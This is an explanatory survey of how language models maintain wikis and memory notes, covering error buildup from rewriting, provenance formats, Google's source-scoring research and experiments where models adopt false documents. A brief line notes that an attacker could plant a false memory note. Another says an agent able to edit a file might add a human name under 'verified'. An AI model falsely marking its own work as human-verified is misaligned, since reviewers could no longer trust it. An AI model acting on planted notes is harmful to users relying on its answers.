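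The extra processing per question depends on how the model reads the wiki. Cochran's agent browsed page by page, for up to 30 turns. He contrasts this with a study by Huerta, in which the model had the whole wiki in its input. Huerta's approach scored higher than retrieval on a small collection (4.38 against 4.08 out of five) but lower on a larger one. In a study by Zhang, a system that retrieved wiki pages as it would any other text used far less input per question than one that retrieved from the original documents.

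### What the wiki itself contributes

Cochran changed several things at once, so he could not say whether the notes or the browsing produced the gain. In *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026), Ming, Li and colleagues at Tencent tested the parts separately, using their own system built on Karpathy's idea. They ran it on three sets of 500 questions. A question might require finding a film's director and then the director's date of birth. The scores, out of 100, measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

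| System | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search for similar passages | 76.4 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| LightRAG, the best rival system | 81.9 | 65.9 | 84.7 |
| Agent that searches repeatedly, plain passages | 77.8 | 66.9 | 84.4 |
| Wiki, with one search only | 72.2 | 60.1 | 78.9 |
| Agent that searches repeatedly, wiki | 83.9 | 73.9 | 91.1 |

The third and fifth rows have the same model and the same agent, so the difference of six or seven points between them is the best available estimate of what the notes add. In the fourth row, a model that searched the wiki once and then answered did worse than one that searched the plain passages once. The notes help only when the model can follow their links from page to page.

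They also lose detail. On a separate test about the works of five Chinese writers, the wiki scored 55.4% on questions that drew on four or more documents, against 46.5% for the best rival, but on questions about a single document it scored 76.0% and the same rival scored 78.3%. Ming and colleagues explain that wiki pages condense their sources and can leave out the detail a question asks about.

Their system keeps an "Error Book", a list of past mistakes and rules for avoiding them. After each batch of documents, software and a model check the wiki for errors, trace each to a cause and write a rule, such as never to link to a page that the index does not list. The model receives these rules when it processes the next batch. Without the Error Book, scores fell by about four points.

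The detected errors were of seven kinds. Links to missing pages made up 29–64% of them, and badly formed references 19–29%. The rest were incomplete pages, pages the model had overwritten without reading them, faults in the index, unsupported facts and contradictions between pages. Factual errors are probably more common than these shares suggest, because simple software can find every missing page, but only a model comparing the text with its source can find an unsupported fact.

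A smaller test, *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes by Using Wiki LLM* (2026), had a similar result. Across 59 questions, the wiki's lead over retrieval was about three times larger on questions that linked several pages than on questions about one topic. The test was a single run, and the retrieval system had only 21 passages to search.

Apart from the word-overlap scores, most of these results come from models acting as judges. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026) found that when the facts were newer than a judge's training data, the judge rated answers on fluency rather than correctness. That is a serious problem for testing wikis, since many people will want one for documents newer than the model. Ming and colleagues checked their judge on the Chinese texts, where human markers agreed with it on 89.6% of 240 answers.

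### Errors that build up in the notes

All of these tests looked at a wiki soon after a model wrote it. A wiki in use changes with every new source, and each time the model rewrites a page, it may drop or distort something. If, for example, each rewrite had a 98% chance of preserving a given detail, the chance that the detail would survive 50 rewrites would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of how AI systems compress what they store, predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of rewrites. Independent losses would slow down as less remained to lose, but a mistake in the notes also affects what the model retrieves and writes next. The survey does not expect this growth in a system that keeps the originals and goes back to them. Keeping the originals is little help against an attacker who plants a false note, though, because the model may retrieve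 the note and act on it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang from the one Cochran cites) found such a decline in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 puzzles that it had already solved without notes. Solving each puzzle meant finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The model was given the correct solutions, wrote notes on how to solve the puzzles, and tried again with the notes in its input. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the notes in one pass over all the puzzles, but when it revised them after each puzzle, it solved only about half by the tenth round.

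The researchers had picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, so chance could explain some later failures, but not the difference between the two ways of writing notes, because the puzzles were the same. They also repeated the test ten times on 33 puzzles. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without notes, 55.1% with notes after one round and 38.5% with notes after ten rounds.

Stronger models and more freedom did not prevent the decline. Four models were free to manage their own notes over 400 steps, and all four improved at first and then got worse. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without notes, 58% at its best and 48% at the end, so its notes still helped. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% without notes to 40%, then fell to 18%, so by the end its notes were making it worse.

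To find out which part of the process does the damage, Zhang and colleagues limited what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes:

| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes freely | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, and sees the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, and does not see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
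| Keeps the original records and writes no notes | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call editing existing notes the most damaging step. Banning edits alone raised the score by about 21 points (first and third rows). Hiding the earlier notes raised it by 20 points (second and fourth rows), so seeing its own earlier notes misled the model about as much as editing them did. No way of writing notes did as well as keeping the records.

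The notes in these experiments were advice on solving problems, whereas a wiki contains facts, which may be easier for a model to copy correctly. But some of the faults that Zhang and colleagues describe could easily affect facts too. For example, rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies, and it could likewise shorten "closed on Mondays in winter" to "closed on Mondays". Their results support Karpathy's rule that the model must never change the sources. They also suggest that the model should open the sources when it answers, which brings back much of the searching that the wiki was meant to save.

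Model collapse is a related but different process that can occur when developers train each new model on text that the previous one generated. Over the generations, the rarer material in the original data tends to disappear. This happens mainly when generated text replaces human text. If developers keep the original data in every round and add the generated text to it, the decline is usually much smaller. Model collapse is also harder to repair than a bad note, which a user can delete, because it changes the model's weights.

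### Notes without a record of checking

A wiki page may cite its source, and even copy it perfectly, without anyone having compared the two. Lupascu and Lupascu (2026) argue in *ElephantBroker* that the memory systems of AI agents have the same problem, because they usually treat a fact that a tool has verified and an unconfirmed remark by a user as equally trustworthy. Their system attaches evidence to each stored fact, gives it one of four verification states and favours better-supported facts when it chooses what the model sees. Its more than 2,200 software tests show that the program works as designed, but they do not measure whether an agent that uses it gives more accurate answers.

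Nous Research's rules include an optional "confidence" field, but the same model that writes the page fills it in. Wikidata uses references and ranks for this purpose, and people maintain them. Google Cloud and a company called Mondegreen.ai have proposed different remedies for model-written notes.

Google Cloud published its Open Knowledge Format (OKF) in June 2026 to let different companies' agents read one another's wikis. *Introducing the Open Knowledge Format* (McVeety and Hormati, 2026) defines it as a folder of text files, one for each concept, such as a database table or a business measure. Each file begins with a few labelled fields, of which only the concept's type is required. The first version had no field for recording who had checked a file.

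Version 0.2 followed six weeks later. McVeety and Hormati (2026), in *Open Knowledge format v0.2 tackles agentic trust*, explain that a page by a human author carries an implicit guarantee, because readers can hold that person accountable. The guarantee disappears "when an agent generates ten thousand concepts overnight". They therefore added optional fields that a program can read before it opens the rest of the file. In their example of a fictional retailer, the file that defines revenue could tell a program the following:

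- "Sources" lists the documents behind the definition, with details such as their authors and when they last changed.
- "Generated" names the agent that wrote the file and gives the date.
- "Verified" lists who has confirmed it since, in this case the vice-president of finance. A file that only machines have confirmed belongs to a lower tier, and one without this field counts as unverified.
- "Status" can be draft, stable or deprecated. The retailer keeps an old formula for its profit margin as deprecated, so that people can still reproduce old reports.
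- "Stale after" gives a date, here the end of 2026, after which someone has to check the definition again.

The format leaves out an overall credibility score because a score would go out of date and users would weigh the same evidence differently. For example, an executive dashboard could show only figures that a person has reviewed, while a test system could accept anything.

An agent can have a correct definition and still calculate the number incorrectly. Version 0.2 therefore lets a company store an approved query in which the agent may fill in only certain values, such as the year. Ordinary software then compares the query that ran with the approved one and rejects the result if they differ. This check is strong, but it suits calculations far better than facts such as the year a museum opened. The other fields are weaker because they are only text in a file. If an agent can edit the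 file, the company needs a separate control to stop it from adding a human name under "verified".

### Knowledge Cards

Ferreira (2026), in *Knowledge Cards*, defines a Knowledge Card as a record of what is known about one narrow concept, which becomes authoritative only when a specialist has signed it. A model may write the draft, but an agent that uses the card must not change it. Ferreira works at Mondegreen.ai, which published the card's technical specification as a public draft in July 2026.

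Her main example concerns a wind farm. A sensor reports vibration in a turbine's gearbox, and an agent has to decide whether to send a repair crew. The card covers one possible cause, flaking metal on the outer ring of a bearing. In shortened form, it contains:

- Concept: this type of bearing damage, as a defined term in an ontology of energy equipment
- Entities: the bearing, the strength of the vibration at a characteristic frequency, and the number of iron particles in the oil
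- Relationship: damage to the outer ring generates the vibration, with confidence 0.93
- Rule: if the vibration exceeds 2.0 g, the particle count is rising and the turbine is in normal operation, the bearing has this damage, with confidence 0.89
- Boundaries: the card does not apply if someone greased the bearing in the past 48 hours, or if the wind is outside the turbine's normal range
- Record: version 1.0, validated, with the expert and the version of the ontology

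Ferreira defines a card by five properties. It takes its terms from an ontology, links each claim to its source, records its limits, has an expert's approval and keeps its earlier versions. The limits are the most original part. For example, if the agent finds that someone greased the bearing yesterday, it must hand the decision to a person, no matter how strong the vibration is.

The card can express its reasoning in up to four layers: plain language, a pattern of signals and thresholds, a formal rule that software can apply, and probabilities. In one version of the last layer, a rule with confidence c gets the weight

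w = ln(c / (1 − c))

so a confidence of 0.89 gives a weight of about 2.1. A boundary gets a weight large enough to outweigh all the evidence on the other side. Ferreira states the result as a proposition: if a boundary condition holds, the probability of a positive conclusion is zero. Read as a claim about the bearing, this would be wrong, since fresh grease does not repair damaged metal. It makes sense only as a limit on what the agent may conclude from the card. The protection also depends on the maintenance crew having recorded the greasing.

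The example has a flaw that an expert should have caught. Ferreira describes the layers as the same inference in increasingly formal terms, but the pattern requires a rising vibration and more than 15 iron particles per million, and the formal rule requires neither. If the vibration is steady at 2.1 g and the particle count has risen from 5 to 8, the rule indicates damage but the pattern does not. The card is marked as validated by an anonymous engineer, although the paper says a named engineer will approve it. The card is only an illustration, but people miss such errors when they approve long, plausible drafts.

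### How the cards compare with the alternatives

Ferreira compares the card with three other ways of supplying knowledge to an agent. One is the open-source project TrustGraph's context graph, a knowledge graph that also records when each fact was true and which documents it came from.

| | Terms fixed by an ontology | Software can check the reasoning | States its own limits | Expert approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
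| GraphRAG and similar graphs | No | Partly | No | No |
| Open Knowledge Format | No | No, only a language model can reason over it | No | No |
| TrustGraph's context graph | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Knowledge Card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The comparison favours the card partly because it has no column for provenance. Provenance is one of the card's five properties, and the context graph would do well on it by Ferreira's description. The row for the Open Knowledge Format describes the June version, but since July a file in that format can optionally record an expert's approval and the date it expires.

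The two formats differ mainly in how much work they require. A company can fill thousands of files in Google's format overnight and have people check the few that matter. Every Knowledge Card needs an ontology and an expert before anyone may rely on it, so each card is more valuable but a large collection is much harder to produce.

There is little evidence so far that the cards work. Ferreira reports prototypes in the energy and pharmaceutical industries, but no test of whether agents decide better with the cards than with a manual or a wiki page. She also gives no figure for the cost of expert review, which may determine whether companies adopt them. If an engineer spent two hours on each card at 100 dollars an hour, cards for 500 types of fault would cost 100,000 dollars, and every revision would need another review. That could be worthwhile for a wind farm that sends out expensive repair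 crews, but it would not be for the history of a town.

### Deciding what is true when someone asks

Tim Kellogg, a software architect who builds AI agents, avoids having to approve information when it is written to the store. His blog post *Knowledge Graphs* (Kellogg, 2026) describes a graph he uses to follow AI news. It has fixed entity types, such as person, organisation and model, and fixed relations, such as "released", "predicts" and "criticizes". The graph "doesn't store facts, it just stores observations", and what is factual is decided only when someone asks a question.

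In the museum example, such a graph would store the guidebook's date of 1911 and the newspaper's date of 1912 as separate observations. Neither would replace the other, so the date rule could not delete the better one. If the town archive later found the original invitation, the next answer could use it without anyone finding and correcting old pages. Wikidata also stores conflicting claims, but its editors rank them in advance. Kellogg's method has no ranking to maintain, but a model has to judge the evidence afresh each time and may judge it differently from one answer to the next.

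Kellogg opens his post by saying that he hates knowledge graphs. His main objection comes from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay arguing that AI methods which improve as computing power grows win in the long run. An ontology does not improve by itself when a better model comes out. Experts have to design it, and it leaves out anything that they, or more often a committee, did not think important.

He now favors graphs for tasks that need completeness. Language models are poor at going through every case systematically, and they find different things each time they read notes written in plain prose. A graph gives them a list to work through. Kellogg told an agent to report anything surprising, defined as anything that conflicted with what the graph already held, and says that over the next 12 hours it sent him news he would otherwise have missed. When he had tried this with plain text, he had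 to describe "surprising" at such length that he had in effect designed an ontology. Ordinary code can also search a graph much faster and more cheaply than a model can reread notes.

Kellogg describes his experience with one graph and reports no measurements. His experience fits the insurance experiments, in which someone had to write down how the data connect, whatever the format. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models do best with the original records, since an observation is much closer to a record than a rewritten summary is. Kellogg does not explain how the model should weigh one observation against another. If ten websites in the graph give 1911 and one newspaper gives 1912, the model still needs some way to tell that the newspaper is the better source.

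## Google's Knowledge Vault and the scoring of sources by the facts they state

A graph of observations like Kellogg's needs a rule for weighing one source against another. Google researchers had applied such rules to much of the web a decade earlier. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) gave each of 1.6 billion triples a probability of being true. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) scored 5.6 million websites by how often the facts they state are true. Neither system became a product. Both used statistical methods that a person can follow step by step, which is harder when a language model weighs the evidence.

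### The graph Google already had

Google launched its Knowledge Graph in May 2012 to show facts directly in search results, often in a box beside the links. It held 18 billion facts about 570 million things within seven months, and 500 billion facts about 5 billion things by 2020. Google draws the facts from Wikipedia, licensed databases and other sources, but has not documented how the system works. The boxes often gave no source. In 2016 Dario Taraborelli, head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, objected that this made it harder for people to verify what they read.

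Google's graph required 99% accuracy, according to the slides of Dong's talk *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (2014). Relying on human contributions and existing databases to meet that standard left large gaps. In Freebase, a public graph that supplied part of it, 71% of people had no birthplace in October 2013 and 75% had no nationality. Knowledge Vault was meant to fill such gaps with programs that extracted facts from the web.

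### How a triple got its probability

1. Programs called extractors read web pages and wrote down triples. They covered running text, page layout, tables, and the labels that site owners add for search engines. Some learned from Freebase. Given that Barack and Michelle Obama are married, for example, a program collected sentences that mention both and learned which wordings indicate marriage.
2. A classifier combined the extractors' results. For each triple, it considered how many sources each extractor had found it in and how confident the extractor was. It learned separate weights for each relation, since an extractor may be good at birthplaces and poor at employers.
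3. Other models estimated how likely the triple was from the rest of Freebase alone, without looking at the web. One had learned rules such as that two people with a child in common are probably married. This estimate is the prior.
4. A final classifier combined the web evidence with the prior, and a last adjustment turned its score into a probability.

The researchers give the example of Barry Richter, an ice hockey player. The extractors found two indirect statements that he had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which gave the triple a probability of 0.14. The prior raised the probability to 0.61 because Freebase recorded that he was born and raised in Madison.

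The prior can also catch mistakes. If an extractor returned Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace, the fact that he was president of the United States would count against it. But a prior favours whatever is typical, so it would favour the local university even for a Madison native who studied elsewhere.

Of the 1.6 billion triples, 271 million had a probability of 0.9 or more. Web evidence alone had put only about 100 million in that range. About a third of the 271 million were not yet in Freebase.

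### What the probabilities were worth

Knowledge Vault's probabilities were well calibrated against Freebase, in that about 90% of the triples with a probability of 0.9 agreed with it. If Freebase had a birthplace for someone, the researchers counted any other birthplace as false, and if it had none, they left the triple out of the test. The test therefore didn't measure accuracy on the facts missing from Freebase, which Knowledge Vault was supposed to supply.

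To test the system against human judgment as well as Freebase, raters researched 1,000 triples by hand, but they could not settle 305 of them. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random true triple above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The full system scored 0.959 when Freebase supplied the answers and 0.869 when the raters did. The prior alone fell from 0.943 to 0.843, and the extractors from 0.872 to 0.852. The prior probably lost most because it had learned from Freebase.

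Good calibration also did not make the triples accurate enough for the Knowledge Graph. If 95% of the 271 million confident triples were true, more than 13 million would be false, five times as many as a 99% accuracy standard allows.

In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014) examined 25 false triples from an earlier collection and found that only one of the errors was on the web page itself. In the others, one of Google's extractors had misread the page, for instance by taking the Broadway show *Les Misérables* for the novel. Anyone who used these triples to judge websites would have blamed the websites for the extractors' mistakes.

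### How much one source counts

The rule that Google's researchers used for weighing sources comes from *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009). Suppose that a fact has one true value and n possible false ones. A source of accuracy A gives the true value with probability A. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the false values, so each has probability (1 − A)/n. Dividing the first probability by the second gives nA/(1 − A), which measures how strongly the source's statement supports a value. Taking logarithms makes it possible to add up the support from several sources:

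vote = ln(nA/(1 − A))

For the museum in the previous section, we can assume that there are ten plausible wrong years. A newspaper with an accuracy of 0.9 gives 1912, and two websites, each with an accuracy of 0.6, give 1911.

- The newspaper adds ln(10 × 0.9/0.1) = ln 90, or about 4.50, to 1912.
- Each website adds ln(10 × 0.6/0.4) = ln 15, or about 2.71, to 1911, which makes 5.42.
- The nine years that nobody gives have a vote of zero.

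To get probabilities, the method raises e to each total and divides each result by the sum of the results. For 1911 this is 225/(225 + 90 + 9), or 0.69, and for 1912 it is 0.28. The two mediocre websites outweigh the good newspaper because two wrong websites would be unlikely to pick the same wrong year out of ten.

If one website copied the year from the other, its vote should not count. The probability of 1912 is then 90/(90 + 15 + 9), or 0.79, which makes the newspaper's year the most likely. Usually nobody knows for certain who copied. Suppose there is a 40% chance that one website copies from the other, and that a copier takes 80% of its values from the original. The method then counts 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 68%, of the second website's vote. The probabilities of the two years are then almost equal, at 0.49 for 1911 and 0.46 for 1912.

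With ten independent websites giving 1911, the newspaper's date would be more probable only if the newspaper made fewer than one mistake in 50 billion facts. If all ten had copied a single website, the newspaper's date would have a probability of 0.79, as before. The result therefore depends much more on which websites copied from others than on the newspaper's exact accuracy.

The result also depends on how many false values are assumed to be possible. If 1911 were the only possible wrong year, the newspaper's year would have a probability of 0.80 even against two independent websites. With 100 possible wrong years, the websites' year would have a probability of 0.96. Real mistakes also cluster on particular values. If builders finished the museum in 1911, many people might give that year independently, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than the formula implies. A variant of the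 method uses the data to estimate how common each wrong value is.

The rule also allows only one true value per fact, though a person can have several children or professions. In the 2014 paper on knowledge fusion, Dong and colleagues looked at 20 correct triples that their system had given a probability of zero. For 13 of them, the question had several right answers. For the other seven, the values differed only in how specific they were, as when one page gives California as Steve Jobs's birthplace and another gives the United States.

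### Finding copies and estimating accuracy

Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because two careful sites will both have the right answer. Suppose sources are wrong 20% of the time, each item has ten possible false values, and copiers take 80% of their values from other sources. By the formula in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, each true value that two sites share multiplies the odds of copying between them by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies the odds by about 40, and each disagreement divides them by five.

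This requires knowing which values are true, which requires knowing how accurate the sources are and which sources copied. The method starts with a guess, then repeatedly estimates the links between sources, the probability of each value, and the accuracy of each source, which is the average probability of the values it gives.

The researchers illustrate this with five websites that list the employers of five database researchers. Site 1 is right about all five. Site 3 has three errors, and sites 4 and 5 copied from it with some changes. A simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

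| Estimated accuracy | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After round 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| After round 4 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| After round 11 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Actual accuracy | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

After the first round, the three linked sites still look slightly more accurate than site 1. But the method now discounts their votes, so sites 1 and 2 can outvote them where those two agree. This raises site 1's estimated accuracy, and by the fourth round its vote is enough to settle the last employer, which no other site has right. The researchers made up this tiny example, but it shows how the method can find the best source without anyone naming it in advance.

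In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Google's researchers also tried replacing the starting value of 0.8 for every source with the share of that source's triples that agreed with Freebase. This cut the calibration error from 0.042 to 0.004. The method was meant to go beyond curated graphs such as Freebase, but it worked best when it started from one. Part of the gain may only be closer agreement with Freebase, because the results were judged partly against it.

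### Separating bad websites from bad extractors

*Knowledge-Based Trust* added a step before the vote to decide whether a page states what an extractor took from it. The paper's example has eight web pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. The extractors make so many mistakes that USA and Kenya each turn up 12 times, so counting extractions would produce a tie.

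1. Each extractor gets two ratings: how often it finds a triple that is on the page, and how often it reports one that isn't. From these, the method works out how much to believe the extractor when it reports a triple and when it doesn't.
2. For the first page, four extractors report USA. Their votes add up to 11.7, so the page almost certainly states it. For the sixth page, only a poor extractor reports USA, and three better ones do not. The total is −9.4, so the method treats the report as a misreading.
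3. The pages then vote by the rule above. With an accuracy of 0.6 for every page and n = 10, USA gets 4 × 2.7 and Kenya 2 × 2.7. The probabilities are 0.995 and 0.004.
4. The method re-estimates the accuracy of each page and the ratings of each extractor, and repeats the steps.

Many pages supplied too few facts to judge. Google's programs could extract only one triple from each of more than a billion pages. One version of the method merged such pages with others on the same website.

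### Scores for 5.6 million websites

Google's researchers ran the method on 2.8 billion triples from more than 2 billion pages. They could score 119 million pages and 5.6 million of the 26 million websites in the data. Just over half of those 5.6 million websites scored above 0.8 for accuracy.

The researchers then checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, as when a site about Hindi films repeatedly states that the films are in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites also scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's score based on links from other pages. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

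These results show the researchers' main point, that popularity and accuracy are different. They show less about whether a site is reliable on the subject a reader cares about, because the extractors could recognise only the kinds of fact in Freebase's schema, such as birthplaces and nationalities. A site that gave every film's release date correctly would score high even if it also published bad medical advice.

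### When most sources share an error

Li, Dong and colleagues (2012), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, collected flight data from 38 websites and share data from 55, and compared several ways of choosing among conflicting values. They treated the airline's own website as correct for 100 flights, and the majority value among five well-known financial sites as correct for shares. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on one day, and the flight results show what happens when errors spread.

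| Method | Flights | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| Votes weighted by estimated accuracy | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Same, with similar values, formats and copies considered | 94.3% | 89.2% |
| Same, given the sources' real accuracy and known copiers | 96.0% | 95.8% |

On flight data, 11 of the 15 methods that estimated how trustworthy each source was did worse than a plain majority vote. Several groups of websites shared the same data, including a group of five with 71% accuracy and a group of four with 53%. Because these sites agreed with each other, their wrong values looked right. The methods therefore rated them as accurate and the more accurate sites as inaccurate, and repeating the estimates reinforced the error.

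Detecting copying fixed much of this for flight data, but not for stock data. With stocks, the method treated figures that differed slightly from the correct one as shared errors and mistook independent sites for copiers.

Even the best method fails when nearly every source is wrong. Li and colleagues examined 20 of its mistakes on flights. In seven, more than half of the websites gave the wrong value, while the airline and at most three others had the right one. Copy detection helps little in such cases, because once the method accepts a shared error as true, it treats the error as weak evidence of copying (a factor of 1.2) instead of strong evidence (40). A person would trust the airline about its own flights because of how the airline gets the information, which a count of agreeing sources does not capture.

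Google did not run full copy detection across the web. Comparing every pair among 5.6 million websites would take about 16 trillion comparisons, and *Knowledge-Based Trust* leaves the problem open. Knowledge Vault counted each web domain only once per triple, which does not catch a claim that has spread across a hundred domains.

The copy test checks whether sources share an origin, so in principle it could also link two websites that took the same invented date from one chatbot. It would fail if most other websites had used the chatbot too.

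### What became of the projects

After press reports about Knowledge Vault in August 2014, Google said it was a research project, not a service. *Knowledge-Based Trust* drew more attention because people expected Google to start ranking websites by truthfulness. In March 2015, Google's John Mueller said it was only a paper and Google did not use it for ranking, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2015). A Google spokesperson told Communications of the ACM for *True or False?*, "This was research." Google does not document its Knowledge Graph, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses parts of the method.

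Researchers continued to discuss the idea. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build knowledge bases, describes the principle that good sources make statements more credible and correct statements make sources more credible.

### Reliability scores for language models

Recent retrieval systems apply the same principle by scoring sources before a language model reads them. Separate experiments have directly tested how a model weighs conflicting sources without such scores.

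*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes the system closest to Google's approach. The system keeps a reliability score and a usefulness score for each source. It draws more often on useful sources and ranks documents from reliable sources higher. After each answer, it scores the documents it used, sentence by sentence, and updates both scores for their sources. A source's scores therefore depend on its record in earlier answers, as a website's score in Google's approach depended on the facts it had stated.

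A simpler method is to set the scores by hand. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a search that combines a document's relevance with a reliability score the developer assigned to its source. On some questions it did worse than ordinary retrieval, and the test was too small to check for statistical significance. The researchers did not test attacks that put a trusted label on misleading text. They suggest adding a check of the content itself.

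*ReliableRAG* (2026) uses a language model, GLM-4-Flash, to rate the credibility of each document and each triple from 0 to 10. Its AUC was 0.86 for documents but only 0.67 for triples, where guessing would give 0.5. Triples are probably harder to rate because a document gives the model context and other claims to judge by, while a triple such as (museum, opened in, 1911) leaves it with little more than what it already knows about the museum. The researchers expect stronger models to do better.

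## Experiments in which a model's own knowledge and its sources disagree

Google's researchers scored websites and used the scores to settle disagreements. A language model that reads a document before it answers usually has no such score, and the document may contradict what the model holds in its weights. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and most of them study it in three steps:

1. They ask the model a question without any document and record its answer.
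2. They find or write a document that gives a different answer.
3. They ask again with the document in the prompt and see which answer the model gives.

The way experimenters create a false document greatly affects whether a model follows it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two well-known studies that seem to contradict each other. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced the right name in a real passage with a wrong one, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. A passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the right name, which probably made the false version less believable.

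### Altered doses, dates and names

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with a text that contained the answer, and the researchers altered that answer by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, invented or comical ones.

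The first three columns of figures cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, and the last column covers the reverse.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Switched to the wrong document | Gave neither | Adopted a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
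| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

The paper's headline figure, that models override their own correct knowledge over 60% of the time, holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Claude Opus did so half as often as GPT-4o and accepted correct documents just as often, so it was better at telling correct documents from incorrect ones. All six models tested are now old.

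Large alterations fooled the models less often than small, plausible ones, which a human reader would miss too. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The right answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It kept that answer when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg, but switched to 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but not "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

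Models followed documents less often when they were more confident in their own answers, which Wu and colleagues measured as the probability a model gave to the words of its answer. For every ten points of extra probability, the share of cases in which the model followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. As a correction, they ranked the confidence of the model's own answer and of its answer with the document, each against other answers of the same kind, and kept the higher-ranked one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also wrongly rejected a correct document in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%.

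Adding four more documents on similar subjects reduced how often GPT-4o followed the wrong document from 58% to 38%. How often Claude Opus followed wrong documents changed less, but it adopted correct ones only 78% of the time, down from 90%.

### Newer models and a single false sentence

Newer models still have this problem. Jeripity Venkata tested five models from 2024 to 2026 on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and their makers. In the first version of the test, each question followed one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director. In the second, the model answered the question first and was told in the next message that a new source disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. "Famous" questions are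 the third whose subjects had the most Wikipedia readers, and "obscure" questions are the third whose subjects had the fewest.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After answering, obscure | After answering, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
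| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The problem is smaller than these figures suggest. Without any document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so following the false sentence often replaced one wrong answer with another. Also, someone who states a fact and then asks about it may want that fact repeated. The last column supports this reading for the three commercial models, which deferred to the sentence by default but could largely ignore it when told to.

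Some of the resistance also occurred because the false sentences were absurd. For example, Llama rejected the claim that the father of the American senator Rand Paul was Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king who lived about 3,800 years ago.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) found the same deference in Claude Opus 5, a model from this year. The model was given an unsupported record in a made-up assignment task. It adopted the record's false code in 57 of 60 cases when the record arrived as the output of a software tool, and in all 60 when it was pasted into the message. This was one task with one model, but it gives no reason to think that the model trusted the record because it came through an official-looking channel.

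### Telling a model to check its source

Telling a model to use its own knowledge would also lead it to reject correct documents, but Jeripity Venkata's test contained only false ones. Lai and Huang (2026) tested both kinds in *FutureBench*. For each of 3,629 questions about dated news events, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true passage, a false one of similar length and one that left the question open. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended and some after.

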